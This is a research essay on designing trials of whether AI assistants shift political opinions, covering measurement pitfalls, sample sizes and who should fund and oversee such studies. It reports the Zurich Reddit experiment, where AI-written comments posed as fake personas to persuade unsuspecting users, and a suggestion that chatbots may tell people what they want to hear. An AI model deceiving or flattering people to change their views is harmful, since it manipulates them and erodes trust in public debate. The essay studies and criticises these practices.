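Green and Platzman (2022), in *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times*, examined three American panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. According to PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise*, they found party attachments about as stable as in panels going back to the 1950s. Larger shifts appeared only over several years. A six-month trial would probably find no effect on party identification even if assistants were changing many opinions about policy.

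Affective polarization is easy to change for a few days, but it is hard to make the change last for months. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines 77 treatments from 25 studies. The treatments reduced hostility by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Repeating the treatments did not make the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting.

Affective polarization can also change when beliefs about policy do not. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, some participants talked with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed with them on an issue. They ended up 5.3 points less polarized than participants whose chatbot agreed with them but posed as a supporter of their own party. The paper equates 2 points with about three years of the national trend, so this would be about eight years'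 worth. Yet these participants' positions on the issue did not measurably change. Other participants talked with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party and disagreed with them. They became less polarized mainly because they liked their own party less, which few people would consider an improvement.

Researchers should still ask about party loyalty and affective polarization, if only for comparison with the 2020 experiments. But a null result on these outcomes would be weak evidence that assistants don't change beliefs.

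### Opinions can converge around the same average

Suppose six people rate an immigration bill from 0 to 10 before and after using an assistant:

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 5 | 2.9 |
| After, if views converge | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
| After, if views divide | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 4.1 |

An assistant can nearly eliminate disagreement or deepen it without changing the average opinion, so a comparison of averages would show no effect. Researchers can detect both changes by comparing the standard deviation of ratings between the randomly assigned groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instead used the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each discussion group. Discussion narrowed that distance in every condition, and narrowed it most among people who had prepared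 with an AI. This measure suits a small group, but in a trial with thousands of people it would depend on only the two with the most extreme opinions.

People's ratings can also stay different while their reasons become the same. To detect this, researchers can ask participants to explain their views in writing and have software score how similar the explanations are. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, used such a score. Opinions that agents wrote without interviewing the user about the topic had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview had the same opening.

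AI wrote those texts, so they don't show that people who use assistants think alike. The closest evidence about people concerns creative work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites studies in which AI improved each person's work but made different people's work more similar, and in which the similarity persisted after people lost access to the AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with political reasoning.

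### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, 73 percent of participants correctly named the effect of creators on political attitudes as a likely purpose of the study. The researchers then compared participants' claims about voting with official records. The treatment had nearly the same effect on people who had falsely claimed to vote as on people who had reported accurately. This is mildly reassuring, although people who lie about voting to look like good citizens may not want to please researchers.

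Direct tests also suggest that the problem is usually small. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers were looking for left the results largely unchanged. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), raises the less reassuring possibility that the hints fail because participants barely read them. People who have had a free assistant for six months will have thought about the study far more than someone clicking through a ten-minute survey.

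The main remedy is to separate the surveys from the assistant. Participants will notice the subscription, but the surveys can use a different name and ask about health, shopping and work as well as politics. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* presented its follow-up as an unrelated study. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) told participants it was collecting opinions to train an AI. Disguising surveys like this requires an ethics board's approval and a full explanation to participants afterwards.

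Researchers can also measure how much participants' guesses about the desired answer could affect the results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes deliberately hinting at that answer. Suppose 52 percent of people with the offer support the bill, compared with 50 percent of people without it. In the last survey, the researchers tell a few people in each group that they expect support and a few others that they expect opposition. Answers move half a point in the direction of the hint. In the worst case, guessing had already shifted the two groups half a point each in opposite directions, so the true effect is between 1 and 3 points.

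### Answers that come from an assistant

Some participants let a chatbot answer the survey. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their work on Prolific. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1 percent of 712,930 submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. But over half of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes or preferences.

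Where participants are recruited matters a great deal. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and estimated that under 10 percent of participants on Prolific used AI, compared with over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

A trial of AI assistants is unusually vulnerable to people looking up answers, because one group has just had a subscription and six months of practice using it. Suppose both groups know the answers to half of the questions, but 10 percent of people offered the subscription look everything up, compared with 2 percent of the others. The first group will score 55 percent and the second 51 percent. This spurious 4-point difference is 0.08 standard deviations on a single question, which is larger than many of the effects such a trial would be designed to detect.

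In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell tested several ways to reduce lookups. Strongly worded instructions cut them by about two thirds. Also asking participants to promise not to look anything up, and asking those who did to stop, halved the remaining lookups, to 3 percent of participants. DeBell detected lookups with catch questions, which are so obscure that anyone who answers correctly has almost certainly looked up the answer. This worked better than asking people, many of whom lied. Questions based on photographs of politicians eliminated lookups, though they may work less well now that people can show a photograph to an AI assistant.

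*Who's cheating on your survey?* recorded people's web browsing and found that 23 percent of respondents looked up an answer at least once. In an American panel that asked respondents to pledge not to look up answers, fewer than 1 percent did so. The study also concludes that lookups do not substantially distort findings about political knowledge. That is probably true of ordinary surveys, but in a trial of assistants the treatment itself could increase lookups. Researchers should therefore put catch questions in every survey and compare lookup rates between the groups.

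Software that detects AI-written text can't replace these precautions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors could recognise answers written entirely by AI, but did little better than chance when an AI agent filled in the whole survey. Undetected AI answers would also distort the measure of diversity because they resemble one another more than human answers do. Recording keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin recommend, at least shows who pasted in an explanation.

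Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) found that outside searches make quiz scores a worse measure of political knowledge. But a quiz that forbids lookups doesn't measure how well people can find facts, which is also useful to a citizen. Assistants could make people better at finding facts and worse at remembering them, so the trial should include a quiz without help and, separately, a few questions that people may answer with any tool they like.

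### Dropout that differs between groups

People who find an assistant's politics irritating may stop using it and stop answering the surveys. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents of a bill, and nobody changes their mind. In the group offered the assistant, 880 supporters and 800 opponents answer the last survey, while in the other group 840 of each do. Support will appear to be 52.4 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, even though 84 percent of people responded in both.

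Researchers could detect this error by comparing the remaining participants' answers from the first survey, but not by comparing response rates. Among the people who stayed, the group with the offer was 2.4 points more favourable before the trial began. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends a baseline survey partly for this reason. Researchers can then adjust for the difference. They should also choose a random sample of the dropouts, offer them much more money to answer, and weight their answers to represent everyone who left.

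### What counts as good influence?

Even an error-free estimate doesn't show whether the effect was welcome. If users become less favourable to a bill, they may have learned what is in it, or the assistant may have steered them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging assistants against the deliberative poll, a process that many people consider fair. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same policy questions again.

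The benchmark works as follows:

1. Hewitt and colleagues took the average change of opinion on 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 people in all.
2. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, talked with it about travel.
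3. For each proposal, they compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the poll.

Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The association was significant for the questions about American policy (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). It was not significant in the control group, but that group was only a third as large, so this is weak evidence that the two groups differed. The six models had similar effects.

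On the 0-to-10 scale, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls on American policy and rose by 0.11 after conversations with AI about the same questions. The increase is uncertain because the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Researchers who measured only averages would have concluded that talking to an AI resembles deliberation.

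Critics can object that deliberation isn't a neutral standard, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. A person who thinks the briefing was slanted has no reason to want an assistant to reproduce its effects. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. Half of the 12 topics come from the Meta Community Forum, a 2023 poll about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll, so the benchmark can't test whether assistants are fair on one of the subjects where people most want to know.

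They defend the benchmark by arguing that people who disagree about where opinion should go can still agree on a fair way to get there. They also don't want companies to train models to match the polls. Writing for the Cosmos Institute, they explain that a correlation of one is not the goal, but that zero or below should cause concern. The benchmark is more convincing as a warning than as proof of good influence. An assistant could use false arguments to move people in the same direction as a poll. It could also move them three times as far and achieve the same correlation.

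*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests another standard: an answer is neutral if people on opposing sides of the issue approve of it about equally. This standard requires no briefing, but people may approve of a vague or flattering answer. Neither standard can replace the direct measures. A change of opinion is easiest to defend when the same people also become more accurate without becoming overconfident.

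### Calculating the sample size

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

The 15.7 is 2 × 2.8², from the formula for the minimum detectable effect. The *r* is the correlation between people's answers before and after the trial. If the earlier answers predict the later ones well, researchers can subtract most of the differences between people that are unrelated to the assistant.

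With no baseline survey, detecting an effect of 0.05 s.d. takes 15.7 / 0.0025, or 6,280 people per group. If baseline and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, it takes 6,280 × 0.36, or about 2,260. These figures assume that everyone with the offer uses the assistant and nobody else does. If the offer raises use by only 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.05 s.d. on the people who use the assistant because of the offer becomes an average difference of 0.0125 s.d. between the groups. Detecting an effect one-fourth as large takes 16 times as many people, or about 36,200 per group.

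| Increase in use | No baseline | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 points | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 | 1,190 |
| 40 points | 39,300 | 29,400 | 14,100 | 7,460 |
| 25 points | 100,000 | 75,400 | 36,200 | 19,100 |

*People per group needed to detect an effect of 0.05 s.d. on those who use the assistant because of the offer.*

These are numbers of completed final surveys, so if a fifth of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit about 45,000 per group to get 36,200. Testing six outcomes with the simplest correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by six, raises the 15.7 to about 24 and so increases the required sample by about half. Registering two main outcomes, such as factual accuracy and policy attitudes, and treating the others as secondary requires fewer participants.

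Asking better questions can reduce the number of people needed more than any statistical adjustment can. In a study of abortion attitudes, Broockman and colleagues raised the correlation between surveys from an average of 0.5 for single questions to 0.9 by combining several questions into an index. The table shows that this cuts the required sample by three quarters. But people have settled views on abortion, so opinions about a new immigration bill will probably correlate less from one survey to the next.

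Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign that asking the same question twice makes people stick to their first answer, as some researchers fear. But *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers. In studies of AI assistants, a question about a bill in the first survey may also prompt people to ask ChatGPT about it, and the survey would then create part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check for this by leaving some topics out of the first survey for a random half of participants.

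The largest saving comes from knowing in advance who will use the assistant. Broockman and colleagues describe a version of this for door-to-door campaigns, in which campaigners visit both the treatment and control groups, talk to the control group about an unrelated subject such as recycling, and compare only the people who opened the door. A trial of assistants could recruit people who have already accepted a free subscription and randomly choose who starts now and who waits six months. If 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second use an assistant in the meantime, the difference in use is 70 percentage points, and with a correlation of 0.8 the trial needs about 4,610 people per group. At $5 per response, the price Broockman and colleagues use in their examples, five surveys would cost about $230,000, compared with $1.8 million for two groups of 36,200. The result would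 apply only to people who want a subscription.

Changes in diversity require a separate sample-size calculation. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a study with two groups of *n* people can detect a proportional difference in standard deviation of about 2.8 / √*n*. Detecting a 5 percent difference therefore takes about 3,140 people per group, and many more if only some of them use the assistant.

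### Who should decide which effects matter?

Even an effect as small as 0.05 s.d. can change which side has a majority. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of the scale, a shift of 0.05 s.d. raises the share of people above the midpoint from 50 percent to 52. Where 70 percent already favour a policy, the same shift raises that share by 1.7 points. These figures apply to people who use assistants, so the shift in the whole public would be smaller.

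The threshold for the smallest effect that matters determines both the cost of the trial and how to interpret a null result, including whether it passes an equivalence test. A company would benefit from a high threshold, because even a modest study could then support a claim that its product is harmless. A committed critic would prefer a threshold so low that no affordable study could clear the company. Researchers also have a conflict of interest, since it is convenient for them to choose a threshold that fits their budget. Statisticians can calculate what a trial would cost at each threshold, but they have no special authority on whether 2 people in 100 changing sides is acceptable.

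People who would live with the consequences should decide how large an effect matters. A panel could include election officials, public health staff and randomly chosen citizens with different politics, and set a separate threshold for each outcome before recruitment begins. Researchers should ask the panel in plain terms, such as how many people in 100 would have to change their minds about a vaccine before it worried them. Members may reasonably accept a larger effect on opinions about tax policy than on false beliefs about when the polls close. If the researchers can't afford to test the panel's threshold, they should keep it and state in advance that a null result will not rule out effects the panel considers important.

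## Who should fund, run and check such a study?

A citizens' panel can decide how large an effect matters, but someone has to pay for the trial, hold its data and check the analysis. Earlier research on technology companies' products has gone wrong at each of these stages, and the failures suggest rules for avoiding them. Someone must also enforce those rules, usually by refusing money, publication or ethical approval.

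### What a company should have to agree to

A company can avoid an unwelcome finding by preventing anyone from collecting the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality devices, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said that any deletions protected the privacy of minors.

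People outside AI companies should choose the research questions. Researchers, election officials and members of the public could publish a list of questions before approaching any company. The company could still decline some, but they would later publish the company's written reason for each refusal, so readers would know which questions it declined. A funder can enforce this by paying only for trials that start from the public list.

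The company should also log every change to its product during the trial. Meta made emergency changes in 2020, and the first paper they affected did not report them. Each week, the company would send a third party the date of every change to the model, its default instructions, filters, memory or search, along with the share of users affected. The log would also list any other experiment that included the trial's participants. The third party would keep the log sealed until the trial ended, to protect trade secrets and stop the company from rewriting entries. Journals could refuse to publish the results without the log.

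The weekly audit partly checks the log. It asks each assistant 200 questions, 20 times each, and the resulting 4,000 answers are enough to detect a rise in refusals from 5 to about 6.5 percent from one week to the next. But if a change affected only ten questions about immigration, the audit would have just 200 relevant answers, and refusals would have to rise from 5 to about 13 percent for it to detect the change. A company could leave a smaller change out of the log with little risk of discovery.

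Before publication, the company should be able to flag only personal information and details that would compromise security. In its pilot, Anthropic could also review accuracy, which is reasonable for descriptions of its own software but could lead to disputes about the findings. A deadline matters too, because researchers waited almost two years for Social Science One's data. The contract could give the company 30 days for its review, let an independent privacy specialist settle disputes, and allow publication if the company missed the deadline. Universities can refuse to sign contracts without these terms.

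### Checks on the researchers

Independent researchers make mistakes too. In September 2024 *Science* published a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20 percent. In 2026 the authors told *Science* that the study, which had won a prize from the journal's publisher, contained errors. A coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset, and the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and that the journal is evaluating those results.

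According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own. The conclusion may well survive, but Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun a paper's analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting it. That check would probably have caught these errors two years earlier.

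A third party, such as a university data archive, should therefore receive the raw records directly from the survey firm and the company, and rerun the analysis before publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure "clean rooms" like those for US census data, where researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking copies away. The archive can't tell from the records it receives whether others are missing, as they were with Social Science One. It could look for gaps by asking a few hundred participants to donate their chat histories and comparing them with the company's file.

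Wider access to data also lets people with a stake in the result attack it. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of an American scientific workshop, public health researcher David Michaels says industry consultants reanalysed studies linking diesel exhaust to lung cancer and turned positive results into negative ones by changing the parameters. The archive should first run the registered analysis exactly as written. Anyone who then proposes a different analysis should have to explain the change and show both results.

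Registering a plan is not enough. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the 2020 study of like-minded sources disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. Disclosing them was good practice, and each may have had a sound reason, but every departure also gives researchers a chance to choose the result they prefer. A paper should report the planned analysis next to the revised one wherever both are possible.

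Some journals offer registered reports, which means they review a study's plan in advance and promise to publish whatever the study finds. A company that already holds the data can get around this. Suppose it privately tests ten features, finds that three cause harm, and offers outside researchers the data on the other seven. The researchers could follow their plans in all seven studies and still not find the harm. Reviewers should therefore approve the plan before recruitment begins, so that nobody can have seen the results. For older data, they should ask for a record of who has already analysed it.

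Authors, reviewers and editors should declare recent ties to the companies, which many researchers who published high-profile papers on social media have failed to do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose a shared database of ties for journals, with retraction as a possible penalty for authors and removal for reviewers. They also want journals to audit papers already in print. But disclosure only helps readers see where to look for influence. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), the researcher Nicholas Chartres said that disclosure does not protect the science. Journals should also keep people with ties to the company under study from editing or reviewing the paper, even though this leaves fewer experts to choose from.

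Finally, the trial needs an observer like Michael Wagner, whose published report is the main reason outsiders know how the 2020 partnership worked. The funder should pay the observer, and the contract should give the observer access to the company's internal meetings about the trial. The observer should keep a dated record of disputes and publish it without needing anyone's approval.

### Who should pay?

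| Source of money | Main advantage | What the funder may want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Large sums, often with access to data | Evidence that its product is harmless |
| Government | Can support long trials that nobody profits from | Findings that suit its policies or its party |
| Foundations and campaign groups | Can fund questions that companies and governments avoid | Evidence for a cause they already support |
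| A fund shared by opposing sponsors | No sponsor controls all the money | Continued influence over the general topic |

Companies have by far the most money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government awarded $267 million in grants for research on misinformation and disinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. Meta could match the yearly average of those grants with 0.15 percent of its research and development budget.

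Government funding can also expose a study to political pressure. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled many research grants partway through, including one for studying heat, air pollution and children's health in New York. The stated reason was that the projects no longer fitted the administration's priorities, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence*. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (September 2026) noted that a Justice Department official had asked journals about "partisan" views. A six-month trial of whether ChatGPT changes political opinions would be an obvious target for such pressure.

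A foundation doesn't face elections, but it answers to its donors, whose wealth may be in technology shares. A group campaigning for stricter regulation would welcome evidence of harm as much as an AI company would welcome a null result. Researchers also have an incentive to find an effect, whoever pays them, because a finding that assistants swing elections would attract far more attention than a finding that they don't.

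### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which funds research on air pollution, has combined money from opposing sponsors since 1980. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the industry and the EPA were poor. Dan Greenbaum, who was HEI's president when he wrote *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives agreed to fund HEI as an independent body whose findings both sides could trust.

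HEI separates the sponsors from the research in several steps:

1. The EPA and the main industry sponsors approve the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a review committee without the sponsors' approval. Nobody on the research committee may work for the EPA or a core industry sponsor.
3. Every five years HEI writes a research plan. Sponsors, scientists and environmental groups can all suggest priorities.
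4. The research committee chooses studies by open competition and oversees them.
5. Each team submits a report of every analysis it performed. The review committee, which had no part in the study, examines the report and writes a commentary.
6. HEI publishes the results, positive or negative, with the commentary. Researchers can also publish in journals whenever they like, without HEI's input.

HEI takes no position on policy because its board feared that readers would see later studies as support for a position it had already taken.

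HEI's findings have gone both for and against its sponsors' interests. In the late 1990s, industry groups and lawmakers questioned two studies that linked fine particles to deaths and were the basis for new air standards. HEI reanalysed the original data and confirmed the findings in 2000. It later funded studies of 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, which found associations with ill health even at low levels of fine particles. But an experiment that exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone found few effects on the heart and blood vessels. Greenbaum is describing his own organisation, but Michaels, a severe critic of industry-funded science, also praised HEI as an example of how balanced funding can offset bias.

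The balance depends on both sides continuing to pay. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute (HEI) $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or $5 million a year. According to HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million in the following year, while industry contributions stayed near $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the two combined fell from 45 to 30 percent. The agency's total payments to HEI did not fall, because its separate contracts for energy research more than doubled. HEI ran deficits in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

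The separation is also less complete outside the main programme. HEI's list of peer reviewers for its energy programme in 2025 includes employees of ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, both of which are on its list of supporters. HEI doesn't specify what they reviewed, and they may have provided technical expertise that few others have. A fund for research on AI assistants should still bar sponsors' employees from reviewing any of its studies.

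Oversight is expensive. In its main programme, HEI spent $4.8 million on studies and $3.7 million on planning, managing, reviewing and publishing them, or 77 cents for each dollar of research. Surveys for the cheaper trial in the previous section, with 4,610 people per group, would cost $230,000. Giving every participant a six-month subscription at $20 a month would add $1.1 million. With oversight at HEI's rate, the total would be about $2.4 million before salaries, which a fund of HEI's size could afford.

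A fund for assistants could copy most of HEI's structure, combining money from several AI companies with public money. It should collect the full cost of a trial before recruitment starts, so that no sponsor can withdraw funding when early results look bad. But HEI mainly solved problems of money and trust, and studies of assistants also depend on access to company data. Only OpenAI can provide complete records of ChatGPT's conversations, whereas researchers can measure the air without a carmaker's permission. Carmakers also had a legal duty to produce the science one way or another. The closest equivalent for assistants is the European requirement that OpenAI assess ChatGPT's risks to elections and public debate.

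### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Ethics boards can stop a study that treats people badly, but only if they have authority over it. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer positive posts did the reverse. Facebook and its academic collaborators published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014 as evidence that emotions spread between people online.

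Facebook's emotional contagion experiment provoked a furious reaction. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies two main objections, that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) explains why US law required neither further consent nor outside review. The Common Rule, which sets federal standards for human research, did not cover a private company spending its own money, and the academics were exempt from review because they received only anonymised data. It was unclear whether Facebook's terms even mentioned research at the time of the experiment.

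Defenders of Facebook's experiment pointed out that companies constantly test changes on their users. KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site, argued that nobody would have objected if Facebook had run the experiment only for internal use. Facebook drew criticism because it asked a general scientific question and published the answer, so stricter rules for published research could encourage companies to keep their results secret.

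PNAS published an expression of concern about the paper but did not retract it. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook was not obliged to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require ethics approval for all research on people, including companies' own experiments. They also suggest a law requiring companies to disclose at least what experiments they run, which would partly address the worry about secrecy.

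### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In the Zurich case, an ethics committee reviewed the study, and the researchers went ahead against its advice. Over four months, they posted 1,783 AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply: one based only on the post, one tailored to the post's author, and one from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds in the forum. For the tailored replies, a separate AI model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

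Nobody in the forum knew about the experiment. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers told the AI that profiled users that it need not worry about ethics, and falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

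When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University thought it had damaged the forum, since members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators said they often helped researchers who asked first. They added that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving unsuspecting users.

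The researchers replied that people came to the forum to hear opposing arguments, that telling them about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the danger of AI persuasion justified doing so. The university judged the risks minimal and the insights important, and said it could not block publication.

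The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with Reddit's rules. This advice was not binding, according to a spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the committee promised stricter reviews. The team decided not to publish, so the deception produced no usable scientific record.

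The Zurich team was independent of Reddit and the AI companies, yet it treated participants worse than Meta and its academic partners had in 2020. The 2020 teams randomised only people who had consented, and a trial of assistants can do the same. If the trial hides its interest in political beliefs, participants should be able to withdraw their data once they learn of it, and the ethics board's conditions should be binding.

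Asking for consent limits a study to volunteers, who may differ from other users. Researchers can reduce this drawback by weighting the results and surveying people who decline. The alternative is to experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

### Partnership or independence?

Only the company that runs an assistant can keep some users on an older model, change how readily the assistant agrees with people in the company's app, or alter which sources it searches. Assigning versions directly also avoids the low take-up that raised the sample needed from 2,260 to 36,200 people per group in the earlier calculation.

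In return, researchers accept experiments the company is willing to run, data it has processed, and the possibility that it will withdraw. They may also avoid criticising a company whose cooperation they will need again. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to ban such partnerships, which provide otherwise unavailable data and can bring academic ideas into products. They advise researchers to ask beforehand whether the company will see the results first, whether it can abandon the project, and how anyone would discover errors in the data it supplies.

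The independent trial should come first because it addresses the broader question of what happens when people start using an assistant, and no company can cancel it. A partnership is worth accepting for narrower questions about a product's design if the company agrees in writing to the rules above. If the company refuses to log its changes or wants a veto, researchers should decline, even if it offers an excellent dataset.

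Running both kinds of trial also lets researchers check one against the other. Outsiders can ask ChatGPT users to turn off its memory, and OpenAI can turn it off for users who consent. Suppose an independent trial with 2,200 people per group finds that memory makes opinions more extreme by 0.06 s.d., while a partnered trial with 20,000 per group finds 0.01. With a correlation of 0.8 and full compliance, the standard errors would be about 0.018 and 0.006. The gap of 0.05 would be 2.6 times its own standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The participants might differ, or one dataset might be wrong, and the observer could use the data archive to investigate.

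| Failure | Rule | Who could enforce it | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta declined to build or share what some researchers wanted | Outsiders publish the questions first, and the company's refusals afterwards | Funders | The company can still refuse |
| Papers did not report Meta's emergency changes | The company sends a third party a weekly log of changes | Journals, and courts if the company breaks its contract | Audits miss small or narrow changes |
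| Social Science One's data were incomplete, and the conspiracy study's public dataset had errors | A third party holds the raw data and reruns the analysis | Journals and funders | Nobody can analyse records that the company never sent |
| Researchers waited almost two years for data, and a company's review extended beyond privacy | The company gets 30 days for a privacy and security check, with an independent referee | Universities, before they sign | Researchers may soften findings to keep the company's goodwill |
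| A study departed from its plan three dozen times, and companies can look at results first | Reviewers approve the plan before recruitment, and papers report every departure | Journals and funders | Earlier internal tests may influence which studies a company accepts |
| Authors did not declare ties | Authors, reviewers and editors declare ties, and those with ties to the company don't judge the paper | Journals | Gifts and shares are hard to trace |
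| Meta's researchers did not volunteer information | An observer attends internal meetings and publishes without approval | Funders, through the contract | Staff can discuss sensitive matters elsewhere |
| The EPA cancelled grants partway through | Sponsors pay the full cost before recruitment | The shared fund's board | Sponsors may not pay for the next trial |
| Facebook and the Zurich team experimented on people without their informed consent | Participants consent, and the ethics board's conditions are binding | Universities and journals | Volunteers differ from other users, and companies' unpublished tests escape review |
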